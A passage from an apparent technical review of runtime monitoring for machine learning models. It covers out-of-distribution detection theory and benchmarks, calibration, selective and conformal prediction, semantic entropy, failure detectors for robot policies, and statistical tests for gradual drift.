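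Larger networks and larger training sets help. With the maximum softmax probability, a standard mid-sized network let through 77% of photographs of unfamiliar objects, while the largest network tested, which had learned from a vast collection of internet images, let through 56%. Even with that network, the Oracle had an error of over 5%. Some of the largest improvements came from networks whose early training had included the collection from which the researchers later drew their "foreign" images. Those improvements are therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise something new, though they do support training on more kinds of thing.

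Instead of using a classifier, a detector can model the training distribution directly and reject any input with a low probability p(x), but a more accurate model can make this detector worse. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers. Familiar ones follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar numbers badly, but it assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

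They give a second example. Suppose the training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with cats and dogs equally common. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector based on p(x) would rate a spaniel as far more unusual than a Siamese. To avoid this, someone has to specify which differences the detector should count.

### Where the boundary lies

Someone also has to decide where to draw the line when images change gradually. Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No step in this series marks the point where the images leave the training distribution.

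The choice greatly changes what a "perfect" detector would do. Suppose a system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones, and the detector rejects all the brightened images and none of the originals. Guérin and colleagues' accuracy figures then imply the following.

| Brightness factor that counts as foreign | Right answers rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
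| 2 | 804 | 196 | 63 |
| 3 | 552 | 448 | 63 |
| 4 | 379 | 621 | 63 |

The 63 missed errors are on the original images, so they stay the same wherever the cutoff is set. At a factor of 2, the detector would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

This is the reason for judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. Others had already tested monitors this way, but Guérin and colleagues named the task out-of-model-scope detection. They also ran six monitors on each of 54 test scenarios, which paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones, for each of two networks.

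The researchers compared the monitors in pairs, once on recognising foreign images and once on catching errors, and the rankings differed. The monitor that draws boxes around the training features clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising foreign images. Thresholds may explain part of this difference. The box monitor has no threshold. The researchers set thresholds for the other five to balance misses against false alarms, and those monitors could have caught more errors by rejecting more images. Still, someone choosing a monitor by how well it recognised foreign images could easily have picked the wrong one for safety.

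Guérin and colleagues also define "foreign" in a way that avoids the ambiguity, by which a *set* of images is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen in advance. This would suit a developer checking whether performance has dropped over a month, but it can't be used to decide whether a car should rely on a single image while driving.

The boundary is much clearer when an input has no correct label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no label for dogs. Any label the network gives will be wrong, so rejecting the input cannot discard a correct answer. An overturned truck is also unusual, as is a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training pictures came from summer, but these inputs have correct labels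 and the network may well give them.

### What an algorithm can learn from familiar examples

Even if designers settle what counts as foreign, a detector still has to learn the boundary from familiar examples alone. Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible. Write D_in for the distribution of familiar inputs, D_out for the foreign ones, and α for the share of inputs in use that are foreign. The error rate of a detection rule h is

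R(h) = (1 − α) · (share of familiar inputs that h rejects) + α · (share of foreign inputs that h accepts).

D_in is the distribution that the training inputs come from, and D_out is the distribution that the unfamiliar inputs come from. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is *learnable* over a family of possible pairs (D_in, D_out) if a single algorithm, given enough samples from D_in alone, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error rate for every pair in the family.

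No algorithm can recognise foreign inputs for every possible pair of training and foreign distributions. The two distributions may overlap, so the same picture could come from either. Whether to accept such a picture depends on how often it occurs among foreign inputs, and the training data contain no information about that.

If the two distributions have disjoint *supports*, meaning roughly that no region of inputs is possible under both, then a perfect rule for telling them apart exists. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this doesn't guarantee that a system can learn the rule, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample.

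Suppose the training sample is 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. If they come from a distribution that covers the whole interval, a detector should accept every number in it. If they come from a distribution concentrated on a million separate points, with foreign inputs in the gaps, the detector should reject almost every number in the interval. The two samples would look nearly the same. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. If the distribution does cover the whole interval, the algorithm must stop collecting data at some point, and some distribution with enough separate points would have looked nearly the same until then.

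Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports, where α is the share of inputs that are foreign. If one input in ten is foreign, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a detector that accepts everything.

Further assumptions make learning possible again. Each of these comes on top of disjoint supports.

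| Assumption | What the algorithm can accept |
|---|---|
| Every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one | Anything within τ of a training example |
| The probability density of either the familiar or the foreign inputs changes only gradually | Small regions around the training examples, or regions where familiar inputs are dense enough |
| The familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) and the familiar inputs have a density | Anything inside the smallest convex shape around the training examples |

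"Gradually" here means Hölder continuity, meaning that for known constants C and γ, the densities at any two points x and y differ by no more than C‖x − y‖^γ. Under the first two assumptions, if the designers also know a limit on how wide the familiar region can be, they can say in advance how many samples will be enough. Under the third they can't, even with that limit. Convexity without a density is also not enough in two or more dimensions, because nearly all the familiar inputs might lie on the edge of a circle, and a polygon drawn through any finite number of them would leave out almost the whole edge.

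Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable whenever the training distribution and the distribution of unfamiliar inputs have disjoint supports, provided the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the result gives little practical reassurance.

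The first assumption, far-OOD, matters most in practice because several detectors rely on distance. Fang and colleagues note that, given enough examples, a nearest-neighbour detector gets the right answer if this assumption holds, the inputs stay within a bounded region, and the ordinary labels are learnable. But halving τ in a space with 100 dimensions can multiply the number of examples needed to cover it by 2^100. Detectors usually measure distance between features for this reason, but the assumption can fail there too. In Li and colleagues' network, the features of dogs lay among those of cats, and no positive τ separated them.

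Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which resemble familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it with their results on gradual densities and convex regions. The impossibility theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so neither paper shows that detection must fail on any particular set of photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data are better behaved than the worst cases.

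### The benchmark results

Defenders of OOD detection rely largely on such practical success. Researchers now compare methods on shared tests, the best known being OpenOOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses it to compare a new detector with 22 earlier methods. OpenOOD has four collections of familiar images, two of small pictures and two from ImageNet. Each is paired with sets of unfamiliar images, some close to the familiar ones ("near") and others less similar ("far").

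Detectors have become much better at recognising inputs very different from their training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compiles results with ImageNet as the familiar set, averaged over four unfamiliar sets of nature photographs, scenes and textures.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.816 | 69.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.910 | 42.2% |
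| Energy | 0.915 | 39.9% |
| SUPREME, which uses images and text | 0.955 | 20.3% |

Changing the method cut the share of images unlike the training data that went undetected from about 70% to 20%. On the nature photographs alone, another method that uses text missed only 6.3%.

The newer methods build on CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned images to place pictures close to texts that describe them. A popular approach gives it the familiar labels together with a large set of unrelated words. For an image h, it computes

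S = Σ_labels exp(cos(h, e)/T) / [ Σ_labels exp(cos(h, e)/T) + Σ_others exp(cos(h, e)/T) ]

where e is the network's representation of a word and cos measures how well the image matches it. An aeroplane shown to a cat-dog system matches unrelated words such as "aircraft" far better than "cat", so S is low. Xu and colleagues improve the choice of unrelated words. A poor choice causes false alarms, as when a picture of a triceratops matches the name of a genus of ferns better than its own label.

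This partly answers Li and colleagues, who mainly criticised classifiers that had seen only their own labels. CLIP has information about the rest of the world, and the score compares the familiar labels with alternatives. But aeroplanes and textures aren't new to CLIP, only missing from the list of labels. A good result shows that the system can detect common things that don't belong, which is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would detect a sensor fault or a medical condition that hardly appears on the internet.

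Results on near-OOD images are weaker. When Li and colleagues applied the maximum softmax probability to a large CLIP network, it let through 54% of textures and 69% of images in ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of other kinds of object. The texture result is more relevant to a company that wants its invoice system to reject holiday photographs, while the ImageNet-OOD result is probably more relevant to rejecting a credit note that looks like an invoice.

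No method performs best in every test. The new method in *RankOOD* (2025) fails to flag 47% of foreign images in a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and has an AUROC of 0.836. An older method, G-ODIN, does better on that test but comes last on near-OOD images for every familiar set. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that several established detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and its own method is not the best on all of them either. These results fit Fang and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting. A deployer would do better to test a few detectors on the unusual inputs it expects than to pick the leaderboard's top performer.

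The benchmarks may also undervalue these detectors, because a detector's AUROC falls when it gives a low score to a familiar image, even if the network has misclassified that image and a monitor should reject it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which applies 21 detection methods to 56 versions of one network design, therefore also reports AUROC separately for familiar images that the network got right and those it got wrong. A score can be mediocre at recognising foreign inputs and still be useful for catching errors. The maximum softmax probability was tested for both purposes when it was first proposed.

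## Can a model tell when its own answer is likely to be wrong?

Most classifiers output a probability with each answer, so a simple way to catch errors is to distrust answers with low probabilities. This works only to the extent that the probabilities match how often the model is right. Engineers can use test data to measure any mismatch and correct it, and one method comes with a mathematical guarantee. But the measurement, the correction and the guarantee all depend on the data the engineers had at the time.

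### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 90% of the answers it gives with a probability of 90% are right. In symbols,

P(answer is right | stated probability = p) = p for every p.

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 scans. On 600 of them, it gives its answer a probability of about 95%, and 570 of those answers (95%) are right. On the other 400, the probability is about 70%, but only 240 answers (60%) are right. The classifier is calibrated on the first group and overconfident on the second. The usual summary measure, *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps between probability and accuracy, weighting each group by its size, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

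Developers can often reduce overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a constant T, which they choose using examples held back from training. The cat-dog classifier with logits of 6 and 1 gave "cat" a probability of 99.3%. With T = 2, the logits become 3 and 0.5 and the probability falls to 92.4%, but the answer is still "cat".

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are useful. A model that is right on 80% of scans and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which scans to recheck.

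Calibration is also an average over the mix of cases the developers tested. Suppose that, among answers with a probability of 90%, the classifier is right 95% of the time on sharp scans and 45% of the time on blurred ones. If a tenth of those answers in the test are for blurred scans, it is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of the time, and it looks perfectly calibrated. Then the hospital starts using an older scanner, and half of those answers are for blurred scans. The classifier still outputs 90%, but it is now right only 70% of the time. It could do even worse on a kind of scan that was missing from the test, and the developers couldn't tell from the test how much worse.

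Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose making the confidence figure depend on measured conditions. Their parking system would use a Bayesian network, a model of how causes and effects change each other's probabilities. The network would take in readings such as rain, fog and light, along with estimates of the uncertainty in the obstacle detector and its data. It would output a probability that the detector is working correctly, with a variance. A hospital version could use 95% for sharp scans and 45% for blurred ones, but someone would have to anticipate that blur matters, find a way to measure it, and collect enough blurred scans to estimate the 45%.

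### Answering fewer cases

In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when its confidence score s reaches a threshold t, and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = P(s ≥ t)

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | s ≥ t).

Suppose the classifier reads another 1,000 scans. It gives its answer a probability of at least 95% on 500 of them and gets 5 of those wrong. It gives a probability between 80% and 95% on 300 and gets 30 wrong, and a probability below 80% on the other 200 and gets 80 wrong.

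| Lowest probability at which the system answers | Scans answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |
| 80% | 800 | 35 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

A hospital that insists on a 1% error rate would need doctors to read half the scans without the classifier. Even this assumes that the classifier makes fewer errors on scans to which it assigns higher probabilities. If errors were equally common at every probability, raising the threshold would reduce the number of answers but leave the error rate at 11.5%.

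How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how harmful an error would be. If a right answer scores 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, so answering is worthwhile only if p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of nine points, the system should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. With no penalty, it should always guess, which is a reason to be wary of benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero.

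The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. With c = 9, the system breaks even on answers that are right 90% of the time. Once the older scanner has reduced that rate to 70%, each of those answers loses two points on average.

Developers can often improve the ranking by averaging the probabilities from an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. However, the average alone doesn't show whether the networks disagree. If two networks each give "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%, the average is 50% for each label and the total uncertainty is one bit. Both figures are the same if one network gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%. The picture is ambiguous to each network in the first case, but in the second all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement, which suggests that more training data might resolve it.

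Networks that learned from the same examples can also make the same mistake. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested an ensemble of three *policies*, learned programs that turn camera images into movements, on robots doing surgical exercises such as picking up a needle. The detector looked for changes in how much the policies disagreed. It detected 32% of 320 failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of 80 successful runs. It detected 19 of 20 dropped needles, but none of the 20 failures in the same task that occurred when simulated blood obscured the cameras.

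### A guarantee with a condition

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and limits how often the set leaves out the right one. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works like this for an error target α of 10%:

1. Set aside n = 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the right label.
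3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than q.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system outputs every label whose probability is at least 0.15. For a clear picture of a cat, it outputs {cat}, and for an unclear one it may output {cat, dog}.

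This works if the new input's score for its right label and the other 99 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set leaves out the right label only if the new score ranks between 91st and 100th, which has a 10 in 100 chance. Using the 89th smallest score would have raised that chance to 11 in 100.

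The proof does not depend on how good the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. However, the 10% error rate is an average over all inputs. A sign reader could include the right label for 92% of common signs and only 52% of rare ones, and still meet its target if rare signs make up a twentieth of the total. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the system gives a single label. If the only possible labels are cat and dog, a set containing both is never wrong, so if half the sets contain both, the other half can be wrong 20% of the time.

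Leaving the domain breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If all 99 calibration pictures show clear weather, a foggy picture's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank, and will probably be near the top. If 40% of foggy pictures score above q, the prediction sets omit the right label for 40% of them. The output doesn't show that the guarantee no longer holds. When the cat-dog classifier receives the aeroplane, it outputs {cat}, as it would for an easy cat.

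A weighted version recovers the guarantee for one kind of shift, in which some inputs become more common but the right answers to them stay the same. Each calibration score counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common that input has become. If fog rises from 10% of pictures to 50%, and nothing else changes, each foggy calibration picture counts five times and each clear one 0.56 times. Engineers have to know these ratios or estimate them from a sample of the new conditions, and the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. If the calibration set contains no fog at all, there is nothing to reweight.

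An adaptive version instead changes the working target α_t after every answer:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the last set left out the right label and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers the working target by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These balance at one error for every nine successes. Over a long enough period the error rate therefore approaches 10%, however conditions change. It can still be much higher for the first few hundred pictures in fog, and someone has to supply the right answer soon after each prediction. A car on the road seldom gets one.

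### Ten answers to one question

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which depends on its wording as well as its content. If someone asks when an invoice is due, the model could answer "3 May", "May 3rd" or "It is due on 3 May", and the probability of that date is split among these wordings. Each may therefore have a low probability even if the model would almost always give the same date.

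*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures the spread over meanings instead. The system samples several answers to the same question, and a second model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. It then computes

SE = −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the estimated probability of group c, for instance its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean 3 May, two mean 5 March and one means 3 June, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean 3 May it is zero, although ten different wordings would have an entropy of 2.30 if each counted separately. A deployer can make the system abstain above some threshold, which is selective prediction with a different score.

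In the original experiments, semantic entropy was better than comparable measures at predicting whether a model's answer to a test question was right. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is better evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps than it is for any particular error rate in current models.

The method misses errors that the model repeats. Suppose an American supplier writes 03/05 on an invoice, meaning 5 March, and the model reads it as 3 May every time. All ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero, and the company pays two months late. More samples would only make the answer look more certain, because the same model would repeat the error. Comparing the date with information outside the answers, such as the supplier's usual 30-day terms, could catch it.

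### Robots that fail at a task

Robot policies are a good recent test of these scores because people can usually agree afterwards whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a pot on the stove. Many newer policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They build on models trained on images and text, so researchers can try the same uncertainty scores on them.

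Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, did this and compared the results with a detector that reads the policy's internal values. The detector, a small network with one or two layers, learns from successful and failed runs to turn the values from the policy's last layer at each moment into a failure score. They tested it on tasks outside its training data, which matters because, as they note, such policies succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones.

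The scores based on token probabilities worked with only two of the four combinations of policy and simulator, so the first column below averages over just those two to make the comparison fair.

| Score | AUROC on new tasks, two combinations | AUROC on new tasks, all four |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.62 | – |
| Spread over groups of similar actions, modelled on semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.69 |
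| Distance to past successes and failures | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Small network on internal values | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The internal values contain more information about failure than the token probabilities do. Scores for the version of semantic entropy ranged from 0.51 with one policy, which is about chance, to 0.81 with another. It also required sampling ten actions at every step, which slowed the policies to about half or two thirds of their normal speed, while the small network added less than a millisecond.

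A robot can also fail consistently, like the model that misread the date. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a policy with constant outputs may stall or drift off course, which a check for erratic behaviour would miss. Its monitor, Sentinel, therefore has two parts. One checks whether successive planned movements are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. The second check is sensible but hard to carry out. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar video monitor on their surgical tasks with a fixed camera, it caught 20% of failures and raised false alarms on 12.5% of successes. They used a fairly small general-purpose model without extra training, so a stronger one might do better.

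Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine measures of unfamiliarity and uncertainty. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. Its errors are larger on observations unlike those it was trained on. To measure uncertainty, they sample many planned movements and compute their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has widely separated plans, each of which is fine. The alarm goes off only if both scores, each summed over a recent period, are too high.

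Conformal prediction sets the thresholds using only successful runs, so it guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. Limiting misses would require examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect and may not resemble future failures. The experiments tested three kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks and two real ones.

| Condition for an alarm | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
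|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores too high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores too high | Varies over the run, with guarantee | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores too high | Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 87% |
| Either score too high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 100% | 5% |

Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than the guarantee allowed. Across ten settings, the guaranteed limits ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the actual false-alarm rates averaged 16% and 13%. This is probably because the test runs included altered objects and starting positions that the calibration runs did not, which is the kind of situation for which people want a detector. The researchers also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, which the proof doesn't allow.

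Comparing what the robot did with what then happened gave better results. Huang and colleagues trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict the camera picture a few frames ahead from recent pictures and the robot's commands. They then calculated how improbable the actual picture was, and used the conformal formula to set the alarm threshold. With 19 successful runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold was the highest score in any of the 19 runs. They could not have guaranteed the 5% limit with fewer runs.

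They also tried two other scores from the same network. The figures are for a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Score | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The network's uncertainty about the next picture | 4.1% | 0% |
| Distance between one predicted picture and the actual one | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Improbability of the actual picture | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The network's uncertainty was almost useless as an alarm, but the same network could detect most failures once it had the outcome to compare. This is a strong argument for checking outcomes where a system can do so before it causes harm. The overall detection rate of 95.6% probably overstates how well the detector would work in ordinary use, because the researchers staged 230 of the 320 failures. It caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. With a fixed camera further from the tool, it caught only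 46.2% overall.

Changes in conditions affect these detectors too. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested Gu and colleagues' method with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They report the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 · (failures caught) / [2 · (failures caught) + (false alarms) + (misses)].

On one policy running on a physical robot, the detector's F1 score averaged 0.41 across nine threshold settings. A rule that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. That rule scores high partly because more than half the runs failed and F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving successful runs unflagged. Still, 0.41 is poor and means the detector missed many failures or raised many false alarms at typical settings.

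*SAFECAST* addresses this by adding runs with deliberately altered scenes and instructions, both when training the detector and when setting its threshold. This raised the score to 0.54 on that policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 on another, where flagging everything would have scored 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that this does not restore a formal guarantee, and that the detector may still do badly if the robot meets a kind of change they did not include. The method is worth using, but somebody has to guess which unfamiliar conditions to add to the calibration data.

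### Checking the internal features

A detector that reads thousands of internal values can raise an alarm without giving an engineer any idea of what went wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, first break those values down with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that rebuilds each list of values x as a weighted sum of learned features, with weights α_i that are never negative. Training minimises

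‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i α_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero, so that only a few features are active at once.

A feature gets a name from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", only if the description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active and holds up on new runs. The failure score is a weighted sum of the named features' recent activity. If the robot closes its gripper short of the bowl, an engineer can see that the "closing next" feature was active while "gripper near the bowl" was not. This suggests the fault was a decision to close too early rather than an error in locating the bowl.

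In simulation with one recent policy, this detector had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for a detector that used all the internal values. It caught 99% of failures with about half as many false alarms as the other detector, which caught 95%. On a physical robot, its best version had an AUROC of 0.84 on one task and 0.70 on another, with wide margins of error. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little failure to detect. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. For one policy in simulation, written notes based on the features gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

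Forcing a single feature to stay active tests whether the policy uses it. With one policy, this moved the robot's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 features. With another, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. A feature can therefore be a good sign of what the robot is about to do without having the effect its name suggests.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies a similar idea to aircraft. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation. The paper proposes monitoring the internal picture by rejecting a runway position unless the network has found the features on which its positions normally depend.

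The model divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers translated these descriptions into a dictionary of 512 features, with at most eight active in any patch. The training images came from two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures, which look different but show the same task. The researchers classed the half of the features whose activity varied least across these four sources as *content*, such as runway edges and markings, and the other half as *style*, such as colour and texture. About 82% of the weight in the model's final calculation fell on content, which the abstract describes as "almost all". That seems generous. A second model, trained without earlier image training, had 80% of its weight on content but made much larger errors, so the share is not a good guide to accuracy.

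The runtime check then computes

P(in scope) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

where a_j is 1 if feature j is active in a summary of the image and 0 if it isn't, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Because of the limits on b and β_j, an image with none of the chosen features can never score above 50%, and each feature that is present can only raise the score. In one version, the fitting procedure kept 34 of the 512 features, of which 78% were content features.

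Using those 34 features, the check separated pictures that contained a runway from pictures that did not with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers made the second group by cropping the same images so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. This shows that the features carry information about whether a runway is present, which is fairly easy to detect. If all four image sources have clear skies, a feature that responds to clear sky would also count as content, and the check might rely on it. The test did not cover pictures in which the runway is clearly visible but the model misplaces its corners, as in the 184-metre error that Valentin and colleagues caught with geometry.

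## How is gradual decline noticed when the right answers arrive late or never?

The checks so far judge one input, or one attempt at a task, at a time, but a model can also get worse over months or years without any single case looking unusual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and then applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and wrongly flagged seven more people than expected from its performance on the earlier patients. If the decline was steady, the rate of wrong flags rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a month, so someone comparing each month with the one before would not have noticed it.

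To find gradual decline, engineers have to compare groups of cases with those from a fixed reference period. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from hospitals, where the right answer usually arrives, though sometimes weeks late.

### Three kinds of drift

A distribution shift can change how often each kind of input x occurs, how often each right answer y occurs, or how x and y are related. Engineers call a gradual shift *drift*.

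| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | A vision model trained on daytime images is used at night |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms don't change |
| Concept drift | p(y given x) | Possibly p(x) and p(y) | The same symptoms now usually have another cause |

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on monitoring. They note that engineers often don't have the right answers to check a running system against, so they use changes in its inputs and outputs as a substitute for measuring a fall in accuracy. This substitute can fail completely under concept drift.

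Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, and a simple model flags everyone with a fever as having a bacterial infection. Then a virus starts to cause most of the fevers, and a new routine painkiller hides the fever in many patients with bacterial infections.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever (all flagged) | 200 | 200 |
| Infected patients among them | 160 | 40 |
| Patients without a fever | 800 | 800 |
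| Infected patients among them | 40 | 160 |
| Right answers | 920 | 680 |

The numbers of fevers, flags and total infections are the same as before, but the share of flags that are right has fallen from 80% to 20%. Since 20% of the whole ward is infected, a flagged patient is now no more likely to be infected than any other patient.

### Comparing two samples

A *two-sample test* asks whether recent data could plausibly have come from the same distribution as earlier data. One common version works like this:

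1. Take a reference sample from a period when the model worked well, and a recent sample.
2. Reduce each case to something easy to compare, such as the model's output.
3. Calculate how far apart the two samples are.
4. Pool all the cases, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
5. Find the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. This is the *p-value*. Raise an alarm if it is below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

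If nothing has changed, the real split is like any random split, so it should fall among the most extreme 5% of splits only 5% of the time.

The test can miss even a large change when samples are small. Suppose the reference outputs are 1, 2 and 3, the recent ones are 7, 8 and 9, and the distance is the difference between the averages. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 10%. That is too high to raise an alarm, even though the samples don't overlap. With four numbers in each group, complete separation would give a p-value of about 3%. When samples are very large, the test detects differences too small to matter.

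Averages can also match when the samples differ in other ways. A more general distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

where u and u′ are cases from the reference period, v and v′ are recent cases, and k measures how similar two cases are. If both samples come from the same distribution, a reference case is on average as similar to a recent case as to another reference case, and the three terms cancel. With a suitable k they cancel only then.

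### Testing every day

Hospitals and companies want to detect a decline soon after it begins, so they repeat the test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 14 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Daily testing for a year would produce about 18 false alarms on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes.

A *sequential test* avoids this by adding up evidence as it arrives. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of cases wrong, and the hospital wants to know whether that has risen to 20%. The hospital starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after each error and by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, after each right answer. Each factor is the probability of that result if the error rate is 20%, divided by its probability if the rate is still 10%.

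As long as the error rate stays at 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, as in a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient indefinitely, raise an alarm at 20, and keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the error rate had been 20% from the start, the score would typically reach 20 after about 70 cases.

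The weakness of this test is that a long good record counts against a later alarm. After 1,000 normal cases the score is typically so close to zero that a decline would need roughly another 900 cases to push it up to 20. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, solves this by adding the logarithms of the factors and never letting the total go below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log of the latest factor)

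The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a limit h. False alarms now happen eventually, and h controls how often. With h = log 10,000, or about 9.2, the average gap between false alarms is at least 10,000 cases, and detecting a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20% takes around 200 cases.

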